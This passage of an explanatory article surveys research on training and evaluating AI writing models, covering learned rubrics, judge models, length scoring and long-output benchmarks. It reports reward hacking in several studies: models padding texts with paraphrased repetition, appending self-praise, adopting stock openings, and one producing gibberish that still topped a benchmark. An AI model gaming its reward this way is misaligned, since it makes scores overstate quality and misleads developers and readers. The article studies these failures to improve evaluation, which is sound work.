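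In one of the three domains, a language model helped choose the examples of expert writing, even though the experiment was meant to correct language models' taste. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 rated the writing in 400 papers, and Li and colleagues used the 13 with the highest ratings. The other two domains avoid this problem. For stories, Li and colleagues used novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, and for encyclopedia writing, they used Wikipedia articles that had passed the site's own quality review.

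### A good rubric still needs a capable judge

Using the learned rubrics for stories, GPT-5.6 scored the novelists' text about 4.6 points above a model's continuation. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, used the same rubrics but scored the model's continuation about half a point higher. On papers, all four judges scored the experts' text higher.

A judge can fail even on a criterion that leaves no room for taste. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), two judges had to choose which of two responses contained the letter "p" at least 15 times. One judge ran a short program, counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other, and chose correctly in all six runs. The other read the responses without running a program and chose the wrong one every time. The study concludes that the quality of a rubric, the accuracy of the verdicts and their usefulness in training need to be measured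 separately.

### Training a writer on the learned rubrics

Li and colleagues next used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B as a writer. For each task, the model wrote 16 versions, a large Qwen model scored them against the rubric, and training made the higher-scoring versions more likely. The researchers then learned new rubrics that targeted the trained model's remaining faults, and trained again. They learned a third set of rubrics only for testing.

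The table gives scores relative to the human text, which is always set to 10. GPT-5.6 was the judge, so the scores in its own row may be biased.

| Writer | Papers, rubrics 1 | Papers, rubrics 2 | Papers, rubrics 3 | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | – | – |
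| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

After one round of training on papers, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human originals. A developer with only those rubrics would have thought the problem solved. But the model's score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0, and its score on the third didn't change. The second set was designed to expose the trained model's faults, so a low score isn't surprising. The untrained model's 10.4 shows that it mostly didn't have those faults, so training probably introduced them.

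A second round of training only brought the score on the second set back to 10.4. The best evidence of real improvement is the rise from 8.4 to 9.6 on the third set, which the model never trained on. That score put the model level with Claude Opus 5.5, which is far more capable. Li and colleagues rank models by their lowest score on the three sets, which makes it harder for a model to rank high by exploiting a single set.

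The second set also shows how much a rubric depends on the model it was learned against. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and even the untrained Qwen model all scored higher on it than the human originals. Those rubrics detect one model's faults well, but they don't identify expert writing in general.

On the story task, the model had to continue a novel for about 300 words. Its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, the highest in the comparison. However, there was only one round, so the same rubrics were used for training and testing. On the paper task, the score on the training rubrics had risen while the score on another set of rubrics fell.

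Simple counts suggest that something similar happened with the stories.

| | Human | Untrained | Trained on rubrics | Rubrics and counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The trained model's sentences became twice as long, and much longer than the novelists'. In the last column, Li and colleagues multiplied the rubric score by a second score that a program calculated from 12 such counts. This brought the style closer to human style, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The judge therefore gave stories with 27-word sentences the same score as stories with 20-word sentences, though most readers would notice the difference.

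Li and colleagues also tried training the writer and the rubrics at the same time. This raised the story score from 2.8 to 6.0, a smaller gain than the main method produced.

Wikipedia sections improved much less, from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this to the judge used in training, which they think was too weak. The task may also have contributed, because the model had to write about a little-known subject without sources, and a rubric can't supply facts that a 27-billion-parameter model hasn't learned.

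All of these tasks came with a target length. In early experiments without one, models wrote paper sections two or three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher for it.

### The blind comparisons

Li and colleagues also judged the trained and untrained models' writing themselves, without knowing which model had written which text. They preferred the trained model 16 times and the untrained one twice on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories.

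Chance can't explain results this lopsided. If the 18 comparisons of paper sections were independent, the trained model's true win rate would plausibly be at least 65%, and at least 75% for stories. The samples are too small to show much more.

The choice of readers is a bigger problem. The researchers knew their own papers well, so they could judge whether an introduction fit, but they had also designed the method and knew what it was meant to fix. They said the untrained model lost because it wrote mini-papers with too much detail, which the learned rubrics penalise. They may well be right, but readers who hadn't worked on the method might have cared more about something else. For the stories, nothing suggests that the researchers had the literary training of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's expert judges.

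They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version. No blind test checked whether readers prefer it to Claude Opus 5.5, which it beats 8.2 to 5.9 on the story rubrics, or how close it comes to the human originals. The evidence supports a large improvement over a mid-sized model, but doesn't show that the trained model writes better than frontier models.

### Is "human text scores higher" a sound definition of quality?

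RL-XAR treats a rubric as good if it scores expert writing above a model's. Expert writing already exists in huge quantities, so nobody has to pay for new verdicts, and the standard comes from outside the models. A judge trained on Reddit votes can't learn to value something that most voters overlook.

However, a rubric can satisfy this definition by detecting any difference between the two sets of texts. The prize-winning novels had to be out of copyright, so most are probably around a century old. A rubric could score them higher for their old-fashioned style, and a model trained on it might start writing longer sentences with more semicolons, as this one did. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which also trains a model on human stories, measures similarity to human style separately from quality, so that neither is mistaken for the other.

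Li and colleagues have some evidence that their rubrics measure more than human authorship. They divided human papers into three groups by writing quality. The human papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points in the best group, 0.95 in the middle one and 0.37 in the weakest. If the rubrics only detected human writing, the three gaps should be about equal. The result is encouraging, although a language model's ratings probably defined the groups here too.

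The definition fails when the model's text is better. For HoWToBench, experts compared 1,302 human texts that had passed a quality filter with versions by three models. They preferred a model's version in 137 cases, about 10%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts preferred a fine-tuned model's passages in 62% of pairs. For texts like these, the relearning process would search for a rubric that contradicts the experts, and finding one would count as progress.

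Li and colleagues propose repeating the process until it no longer finds a gap between expert and model. But a missing gap can mean either that the writing model now writes as well as the experts or that the model looking for faults isn't good enough to find them. When the researchers used Muse Spark 1.1 instead of Kimi to rewrite the instructions, Muse Spark struggled to find a gap that Kimi had found with the same kind of texts.

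Blind judgments from independent experts could distinguish these cases. The test set would have to include pairs in which the experts preferred the model's text, and a sound rubric would also score that text higher. Li and colleagues didn't run such a test.

The choice of human examples matters even more outside literature and research, where there may be no prizes or peer review to identify the best work. A council that wanted better reports could take expert examples from its own archive, but it would first have to pick out the reports that councillors had found clear and useful. Otherwise the rubrics would also reward whatever its weaker reports have in common.

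## How can training raise a writing score without improving the writing?

Suppose a developer has a model write the street-lamp report 16 times and keeps the draft that a judge scores highest. If the judge rewards anything besides quality, that draft will tend to have more of it too. An example with invented numbers shows how much of the gain in score comes from quality and how much from other features.

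### Picking the best of 16 drafts

Give each draft an amount of craft, q, meaning everything a careful reader wants from the report, and an amount e of some surface feature, such as confident headings. The two vary independently from draft to draft. Each is a standard normal variable, which averages 0 and falls between −1 and 1 about two-thirds of the time. The judge's score is

score = q + 2e.

The score's two parts, craft and the feature, have variances of 1 and 4, so the scores have a standard deviation of √5, or 2.236. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen draft scores on average 1.766 × 2.236 = 3.95 points more than a typical one. Craft accounts for a fifth of the variance and therefore a fifth of the gain, or 0.79 points. The feature rises by 1.58, which adds the other 3.16 points because it counts double.

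If the feature is harmless, the report still improves by 0.79, though using a judge that scored only craft would have improved it by 1.77. If readers mildly dislike the feature, so that the report's value to them is q − 0.6e, that value changes by 0.79 − 0.6 × 1.58 = −0.16. In that case, the report is slightly worse for readers even though its score has risen by almost four points.

A judge like this could pass an ordinary test. Given two random drafts, it picks the one with more craft about 65% of the time, better than most results in LongJudgeBench.

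If readers dislike each added unit of a feature equally, selection either helps or hurts from the start. In real writing, a feature often does harm only in large amounts. The last row of the table assumes that readers dislike departures from the usual amount, and dislike large ones much more than small ones.

| Average change | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +2.30 | +3.95 | +7.25 |
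| Craft | +0.46 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Value, if it is q − 0.6e | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| Value, if it is q − 0.3e² | +0.33 | +0.21 | −0.86 |

In that last row, choosing among a few drafts helps the reader, but choosing among a thousand hurts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in training. At first, high scores accompany real quality, but strong pressure then pushes the model towards unusual texts. The judge's scores for these texts are unreliable because its own training included few like them.

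Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task better. Some researchers reserve the term for cases where true quality falls. By that definition, the example with the harmless feature isn't reward hacking, even though most of the gain in score doesn't reflect better writing.

The example's result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Thorough reports tend to be longer, so a judge that scores longer reports higher will reward some thoroughness along with the padding. If headings replace analysis, the result is worse than in the example.

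### From choosing drafts to changing the writer

Choosing among drafts can only find something the model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning changes what it writes. In a common version, called group relative policy optimization, the model writes a group of drafts for one brief and a reward model or judge scores them. A program then calculates an advantage for each draft:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

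Training raises the probability of the wording in drafts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the other drafts. The next round starts from the updated model.

Scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 give advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, and so do scores of 6.98, 6.99, 6.99 and 7.00. When all the drafts are about equally good, training therefore responds to whatever small feature separates them in the judge's scores as strongly as it would to a large difference.

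Developers can limit this with a penalty, weighted by β, that keeps a model close to its original wording, but *LongWriter-Zero* set β to zero.

Blocking one flaw can also leave others for the model to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties during training on creative writing. At step 25 it added a penalty for stories that ran well over 2,000 words with needless episodes and epilogues. At step 55 it added another for characters who lecture each other on philosophy. By step 85 the model was inventing societies built around things like toothpaste or bridge engineering to deliver a single lesson about pain or authenticity, and the method penalised that as well. None of these habits would be absurd in one story, but a reader who met them in every story would soon tire of them.

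### Unreadable text with a score of 8.87

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the raw model Qwen3-32B-Base in two ways. One version learned from a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number. The other learned from a pairwise judge that writes out some principles, criticises two texts and scores both. A program picked one draft at random from each group as the reference. A draft earned +1 if it beat the reference and −1 if it didn't.

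The scalar version learned to add explanation and praise of its own work to its replies. This material made up 22% of its average reply (417 of 1,872), compared with 4% (58 of 1,292) for the pairwise version, Writing-Zero. Jia and colleagues give no unit for these lengths. Because their data are mainly Chinese, the figures could be characters or tokens and shouldn't be read as English words. Even without the self-explanation, the scalar version's replies were about 18% longer.

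The two methods produced similar habits when training started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. One request was for a text message that used food to comfort a friend after a break-up without mentioning it. The scalar version wrote the message and then analysed its metaphors and their intended effect, while the pairwise version wrote a message the user could send. But when asked for a farewell card for a cat of 15 years, even the pairwise version added five notes on the card's design.

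Some of the scalar version's replies turned into gibberish during training from the raw model. That version still scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, higher than any other model in the comparison.

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Scalar version | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 3.20 |

Jia and colleagues crossed out the score of 8.87 in their table. The scores come from the first version of WritingBench, and the current critic may be harder to exploit. Still, a developer who judged only by the benchmark would have released the worst of the trained models.

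Another scalar reward model scores the in-house test. Jia and colleagues trained it on human preferences between answers to the same 211 requests that the test uses. They report that its scores agree well with human judgments, and it did give the gibberish lower scores.

Their human comparison, which used the versions that started from the instruction-following model, was much less dramatic. Over 166 requests, people preferred the pairwise version 28 times and the scalar version 18 times, and called the other 120 a tie. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five. Against the same model before reinforcement learning, the pairwise version won 47 to 13, which is very unlikely to be chance. So the training improved the writing, but for models that started out competent, the human comparison gave little evidence that the pairwise reward worked better than the scalar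 one.

More than one laboratory has found this pattern. In *RLMR* (2025), training on a writing reward alone produced the highest reward scores, along with much longer replies and worse compliance with instructions. A model trained this way might write a polished report for the council but exceed the 2,000-word limit.

### LongWriter-Zero's three rewards

*LongWriter-Zero* trains a model to write many thousands of words, and anticipates some of these problems. It first trains Qwen2.5-32B on 30 billion more tokens, mostly from books, and then runs 150 steps of reinforcement learning with three rewards.

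The first reward is for length. Another model estimates a suitable range for each brief, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. A text inside the range scores 1, and a shorter one scores its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words would score 0.5. The reward falls gradually for texts above the range. The second reward comes from a reward model for overall writing quality. The third checks that the output consists of a plan followed by an answer, and penalises repetition. The program calculates a separate advantage for each reward and averages them, so that no reward dominates just because its numbers are larger.

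The finished model scored 8.69 on WritingBench, against 8.68 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. On Arena-Write, the team's own set of 100 briefs, it was rated 1447, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which tied for second at 1343. Three graduates tended to prefer its texts to those of the same two models, though they called more ties than GPT-4.1 did as a judge.

The two benchmarks give different pictures of how much planning contributed to the gain. Without the extra books, the model scored 8.12 on WritingBench and 1221 on Arena-Write. When the team also removed the planning step, the WritingBench score fell only to 8.04, but the Arena-Write rating fell to 668. On the usual Elo scale, that 553-point gap means the version with planning would win about 96% of the time. Either planning greatly improved the writing and the WritingBench score barely reflects it, or Arena-Write's judge overrates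 something that planning produces. The judge is Qwen2.5-72B, which the team also used to build its writing reward model, so the two may well favor the same features.

The researchers report that the model fell into stock openings such as "Early morning..." because the reward model scored them well. It also added sophisticated-sounding terms where the meaning didn't need them, and repeated passages with slightly altered wording to reach the required length. One reward favoured reaching 2,700 words and another penalised repeated wording, so the easiest way to satisfy both was to repeat the content in different words. A council report, for example, might give the same savings figure in four sections, phrased differently each time. Stronger repetition checks reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

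None of the three rewards checks facts in any detail. If the savings figure were wrong in all four sections, the model's rewards would probably not drop.

### When the training judge resembles the benchmark's judge

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated training from testing more carefully. During training, the judge Qwen-Plus compared each draft with a reference text written by a language model. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. Whenever the model being trained beat a reference, a slightly better one replaced it. In a separate test, the model always faced the best available reference from the start and ended up scoring lower than before training, probably because it almost never won and so had little to learn from.

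They avoided GPT and Claude models as training judges because many benchmarks use them for scoring. Qwen-Plus, the judge they used instead, was far cheaper but agreed with people on only 75% of pairs, compared with 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Starting model | WritingBench | Creative writing | LongBench-Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.7 → 87.2 | 70.2 → 73.2 | 92.6 → 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 85.0 → 88.3 | 79.3 → 83.2 | 93.8 → 94.2 |
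| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.8 → 87.1 | 77.7 → 82.7 | 90.7 → 92.1 |

A different model gave the rewards, but the separation is incomplete because the writing model still learned WritingBench's standards for good text. The starting models had already learned from WritingBench's training set, which also supplied half of the briefs for reinforcement learning. Qwen-Plus judged the drafts for those briefs by criteria written in WritingBench's style. WritingBench's own critic model graded the reference texts, and the researchers used those grades to choose briefs and order the references.

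That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the gains should then have shrunk on benchmarks with other criteria, yet two of the three models gained more on creative writing than on WritingBench. The small gains on LongBench-Write are weak evidence of shrinkage, because the models already scored above 90. Annotators who compared texts for 100 briefs also preferred the trained models to their closest competitors.

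Lei and colleagues then replaced Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the training judge, and the average over the three benchmarks fell only from 84.5 to 84.3. They take this as evidence that the method doesn't depend on one judge's preferences. The result does rule out quirks peculiar to Qwen-Plus, but not a preference that most judge models share. The judges in Song and colleagues' study agreed closely on rankings, so a second judge model is a weaker check than a second human reader.

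One example they praise is the trained model's poem about desolation and hope, in which moss weaves longitude and latitude and abandoned oil tanks become whale vertebrae. It is more vivid than the earlier model's poem, which ends by calling the land an emblem of life, humanity, society and the future. But the Hemingway-bench judge who objected to four metaphors in five sentences might have disliked both poems.

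Scores can also change when another team does the testing. When Lei and colleagues ran the LongWriter-Zero model themselves, it scored 82.9 on WritingBench, just below GPT-4o's 83.4. It also scored 61.1 on creative writing, about 9 points below a model less than a quarter of its size. *LongWriter-Zero* had reported a comfortable lead on WritingBench, with 8.69 for its model and 8.16 for GPT-4o. Different settings may explain the reversal, but a lead that another team did not reproduce is poor evidence of better writing.

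### Do rewards for code flatten style?

Y Combinator attributes the flat prose of newer models to training rewards for code. To test that, readers would have to compare the writing of two copies of one model whose training differed only in the rewards for code and mathematics. The available research is more indirect.

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that the familiar AI style comes from neither instruction tuning nor training on human preferences. Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 answers from each of 13 models, and compared their frequencies with those in a large sample of training documents. On average, bullet points were 31 times as common in the answers as in the documents, while semicolons were 3% as common.

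Genre could explain much of this. All 15 prompts asked for expository writing on topics such as remote work and climate change, but the training documents included every kind of writing. Human essays on the same topics would also contain "in conclusion" more often than the average web page. Mahapatra accepts this and treats the shift to formal, explanatory writing as a main part of the explanation.

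The case against later training depends on comparisons of four models before and after instruction tuning. The figures are ratios averaged over all the features.

| Model | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

A p-value of 0.26 means that chance would produce a difference this large about a quarter of the time if tuning had no effect. It isn't evidence that there was no effect. In three of the four pairs the average more than doubled, and with only 24 features that vary enormously, the test could easily miss a real change. A single feature can dominate these averages. Headings account for more than four-fifths of OLMo's 104.6, because they hardly ever appear in the documents used for comparison. But Clark and colleagues' results for the Olmo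 family also suggest that later training changes style.

The only cause Mahapatra tested directly was a change to the first stage of training, which rewarded small models (410 million parameters) for spreading their predictions over more possible words. At the highest setting, the average ratio was 0.78, much closer to the ideal of 1 than any commercial model's, and Mahapatra concludes that the small model "outperforms" them on this measure. But its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 48 to 787. Although nobody read its output, a model that uncertain about the next word probably writes very poor prose, so the style score improved while the writing almost certainly got worse. An average near 1 can also hide some features that are far too common and others that are missing.

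The study didn't vary rewards for code or mathematics, and Mahapatra says its explanation is "not causally verified". In the small experiment by Clark and colleagues, a reward for correctness alone had no consistent effect on wording. *LongWriter-Zero* applied reinforcement learning to a raw model using only writing tasks, and the model still picked up stock openings and impressive vocabulary. A reward for writing is therefore enough to make prose formulaic, though rewards for code may add to the effect.

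### How much do the defences help?

In the worked example, even a partial fix helps. If a developer halves the judge's weight on the feature, so that the score is q + e, the best of 16 drafts gains 1.25 in craft instead of 0.79. Readers who dislike the feature gain 0.50 instead of losing 0.16.

Length is the feature developers most often try to control. The obvious method, subtracting a penalty for each token, can reward a useless draft for being short. Suppose a good draft of average length has a quality score of 0.9, and a useless one a tenth as long has a score of 0.1. If the penalty for a draft of average length is 1, the good draft gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the useless one gets 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so training favours the useless one.

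Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply instead:

reward = quality / (1 + α × length / average length),

where α sets the strength. With α at 0.5, the good draft gets 0.60 and the useless one about 0.10. In their experiments, subtracting a penalty reduced task performance at every strength they tried, while multiplying didn't. On a set of competition mathematics problems, their method used 32% fewer tokens than ordinary training and solved slightly more problems, 44% against 41%. In training on human preferences, it kept the reward about as high with shorter answers. That is encouraging, but for writing the reward is the very thing in doubt, and readers would have to confirm that the shorter answers were as good. A strong preference for brevity can also bring back the dense wording that Clark and colleagues produced.

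Lei and colleagues report the clearest figures on pairwise rewards. Training with single scores raised the WritingBench score from 83.7 to 84.5, and training with comparisons raised it to 87.0. The judge also had a good reference text when making comparisons but not when giving single scores, so the pairwise format may not account for all of the extra gain.

A pairwise judge can be better for training even if it is less accurate. On Chinese creative writing, Jia and colleagues' pairwise judge matched people's preferences on 57.5% of pairs and their scalar model on 64.7%, yet only the scalar model rewarded gibberish. The accuracy test used ordinary texts, whereas training pushes the model toward whatever text scores highest. The pairwise reward may have helped because a draft earns the same +1 for a narrow win as for an easy one, so taking a feature to extremes earns no extra reward. But the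 two versions also used different training procedures, so the experiment can't isolate the reason.

A held-out judge, one not used in training, can reveal reward hacking but doesn't prevent it. In the example of the 16 drafts, if a second judge scores the winner and is biased toward some unrelated feature, its score rises by only 0.79 on average, which is the true gain in craft. If it shares the first judge's bias at half the strength, its score rises by 0.79 + 1.58 = 2.37, three times the true gain. A held-out judge is therefore more useful the less its flaws overlap with those of the training judge. The in-house judge in *Writing-Zero* exposed a failure that WritingBench had scored at 8.87, and a second set of rubrics showed RL-XAR's trained model getting worse on qualities its own rubrics had missed. In both cases the developers found the problem by checking a score they weren't training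 on, but a developer who starts choosing models by that second score will gradually make it less reliable too.

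## What happens to quality as the output gets longer?

Developers now offer models with context windows of a million tokens, enough for several novels. A model that can take in a very long document may still not be able to write a good one.

Older models couldn't write very long texts. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, and all stopped at around 2,000, although the settings allowed far more. The cause seemed to be the length of the examples that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. When Bai and colleagues trained copies of one model on examples of at most 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words, the copies' longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The copies shared the same architecture, so the size of the context window can't explain the difference.

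That ceiling is gone. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) collected 30 long essays from each of several GPT models. GPT-4o-mini's essays averaged 28,000 characters, while GPT-5's averaged 313,000, or perhaps 50,000 words.

A model that is 50,000 words into a text also has to use what it wrote earlier, and models get worse at using text as the amount grows. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens and averaged each model's results across lengths. Raising the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered the overall score by 24% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%, while GLM-4.7 without reasoning lost 60.5%. But these results are mostly about reading, because *ATLAS* has no task that requires a long summary. Huang and colleagues found no reliable way to score one without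 depending on a particular judge model.

### Fixing the answers before the task

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LongWeave*, tested long outputs directly. They gave 23 models seven tasks in five domains, with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens and target outputs of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Most writing benchmarks start with a brief and then work out what a good response should contain. LongWeave starts with facts that it can check and builds the task around them. The sales report task works like this:

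1. A program invents a table of transactions and some questions about it. It also calculates the correct answers, which serve as the verifier.
2. The model receives the table and the questions, and has to write a report of a set length that answers them.
3. A judge model compares the report with the correct answers. It measures coverage, the share of questions that the report answers, and correctness, the accuracy of those answers.
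4. A program combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one.

Suppose a report has 90% coverage but only 30% correctness. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.45, while the ordinary average would be 0.60. Good coverage therefore can't make up for wrong figures the way good formatting did in the street-lamp example.

These constraints don't measure much of what makes a report good. A model could answer every question in a jumbled order, draw no conclusion and still get full marks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that LongWeave covers creative tasks poorly. Only three of its seven tasks require new prose: the sales report, a biography and a news article. The others include repairing code and putting shuffled paragraphs back in order.

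The result can also depend on which model judges the writing. Four of the tasks use a judge model, and Xiao and colleagues tried six judges on the work of a single writing model. Its score for news articles, which had to follow a journalists' style guide, ranged from 10.4 to 28.9. Its overall score was more stable, between 30.1 and 31.8 with the four stronger judges.

Scores fell as the target length rose, as these five models show.

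| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 4 (128 experts) | 55.8 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4 | 56.2 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
| o3-mini | 62.1 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | 50.3 | 37.7 | 25.0 |

The tasks with longer targets in the table also had more transactions to analyse and more facts to include, so they would have been harder even for a model whose writing didn't get worse with length. A cleaner test would keep the data and questions the same and vary only the length of the report. The models are all old, and recent ones may do much better.

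Xiao and colleagues also examined 1,400 outputs from one model, Qwen3-32B. In 30% of the failures, the model followed the easy instructions and ignored the harder ones. In another 17%, it never finished reasoning and left too little room for the answer. Invented facts accounted for only 2% of the failures and repetition for 1%. But the tasks supplied the necessary facts, so the model had less need to invent any than it would with an open-ended prompt.

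They then compared the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with versions that Qwen had adapted to million-token inputs. Overall scores were about the same, but the adapted versions did better at target lengths of up to 4,000 tokens and worse at 8,000. Two small models from one family are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that writing at length depends on training for it.

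### How a length score can reward padding

Bai and colleagues also built LongBench-Write, a set of 120 requests that each specify a number of words. If a text is too short, its length score is

100 × (1 − (requested / written − 1) / 2),

and if it is too long, the score is

100 × (1 − (written / requested − 1) / 3).

If someone asks for 10,000 words and gets 6,000, the requested length is 1.667 times the actual length, so the score is 100 × (1 − 0.667 / 2) = 66.7. A text of 14,000 words also misses the target by 4,000 words but scores 86.7, because Bai and colleagues consider short texts the bigger problem. The score is zero for texts that are at most a third of the requested length or at least four times that length.

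GPT-4o separately scores the quality of the text, with instructions to ignore its length. The final score is the average of the two. If the 6,000-word text has a quality score of 85, its final score is 75.8. Adding 4,000 words that repeat earlier points would raise the length score to 100. Even if this padding lowered the quality score to 60, the final score would rise to 80. Quality could fall by as much as 33 points without lowering the final score.

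A higher length score can reflect a real improvement, since a 2,000-word response falls well short of a request for 10,000 words. Bai and colleagues' AgentWrite method has a model plan a text and then write it paragraph by paragraph. On requests for more than 4,000 words, it raised GPT-4o's length score from 5.6 to 86.8 and its quality score from 85.3 to 87.5, although the longer texts sometimes restated earlier paragraphs or summarised too often. When the model wrote each paragraph without seeing the others, its quality score dropped to 80.9, but its length score rose slightly, to 87.3.

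Length also explains most of the lead that *LongWriter-Zero* reports on this benchmark.

| Model | Length | Quality | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Zero | 84.2 | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.7 | 87.7 | 80.7 |
| Mistral Large | 65.6 | 88.3 | 77.0 |

Length accounts for 5.25 points of its 5.6-point lead over Claude, and quality for the other 0.35. Mistral Large has almost the same quality score but finishes more than nine points behind. The benchmark calculates the length column only from the number of words, although *LongWriter-Zero* describes it as "long-horizon structure".

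Keeping the two scores separate avoids this problem. *Writer-R1* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model slightly outscored LongWriter-Zero on long-form quality while writing much shorter texts, so extra length can't explain the lead. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, adjusts quality scores for length and reports results by length range.

### The same prompt, five times

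Most benchmarks use only one output per prompt, but a second output may have a very different length. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt five times in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*. Their main measure of volatility is the standard deviation of the five lengths divided by their mean. For example, texts of 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000 words would have a mean of 6,000, a standard deviation of 1,414 and a volatility of 24%.

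One task was to write a story in 100 sections, about 20,000 words in total. The last row of the table shows He and colleagues' remedy, GLoBo.

| Model | Average words | Volatility | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 88.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 86.7% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GLoBo | 15,651 | 14.0% | 86.7% |

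LongWriter-8B, a model that Bai and colleagues trained for long outputs, wrote far more than the other unaided models, but its output length was also the least predictable. A typical run could easily be 3,500 or 9,000 words long. Claude's length was the most consistent because it stopped almost immediately every time. Consistent length is therefore a good sign only if the average is near the target.

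LongBench-Write's final score averages length with quality, so it can reward padding. A quality score alone can instead reward a text that has barely started. Claude's output scored 88.7% for quality, the highest in the table, even though it was only 176 words, too short for a 100-section story. For that reason, He and colleagues left Claude out of their quality comparison.

Models failed mainly by stopping early, sometimes with a phrase such as "I hope these sections are helpful", or by jumping from the first few sections to the last. GLoBo changes next-token probabilities to prevent both. It blocks the end-of-text token until the final section and also blocks friendly closing phrases. Once a section is long enough, GLoBo makes the next section's title much more likely at the end of a sentence. If no sentence ends within about 100 more tokens, GLoBo forces the new title anyway.

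GLoBo's main achievement is longer output. It made stories 35 times as long as those from its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, but reduced volatility only from 17% to 14%. In their abstract, He and colleagues say that GLoBo increased the base model's output by 148% and reduced volatility by 69%, but those figures compare it with LongWriter-8B.

Preventing a model from stopping doesn't supply new content, so padding is a risk. He et al. found less repetition with their method than with others, and a small blind test with human readers supported the automatic scores. They didn't test any current frontier models.

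Newer models come closer to a requested length but still miss it fairly often. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked two models to write 10,000-word stories in one go. On the first attempt, 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's stories came within 20% of the target, but only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's did.

### Scoring chapter by chapter

One score for a whole story can't show where the writing got worse. EQ-Bench, whose creative-writing judge disagreed with Surge AI's human readers, has a separate longform leaderboard that scores each chapter of a story. If the scores start at 8 and fall to 4, the model probably ran out of ideas or lost track of the plot.

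Averaging the chapter scores would hide the decline, much as averaging the criteria hid the wrong figures in the street-lamp report. A story whose chapters score 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 has an average of 6.75, the same as a story that scores 6.75 throughout.

Developers can also tune a system for this test. *ROMA* (2026), a framework that divides long tasks among AI agents, includes a writing prompt optimised for EQ-Bench's longform test. The prompt contains instructions to use strong imagery, engage readers emotionally and follow the brief faithfully. As with training against a judge, a higher score with such a prompt doesn't necessarily mean a better story.

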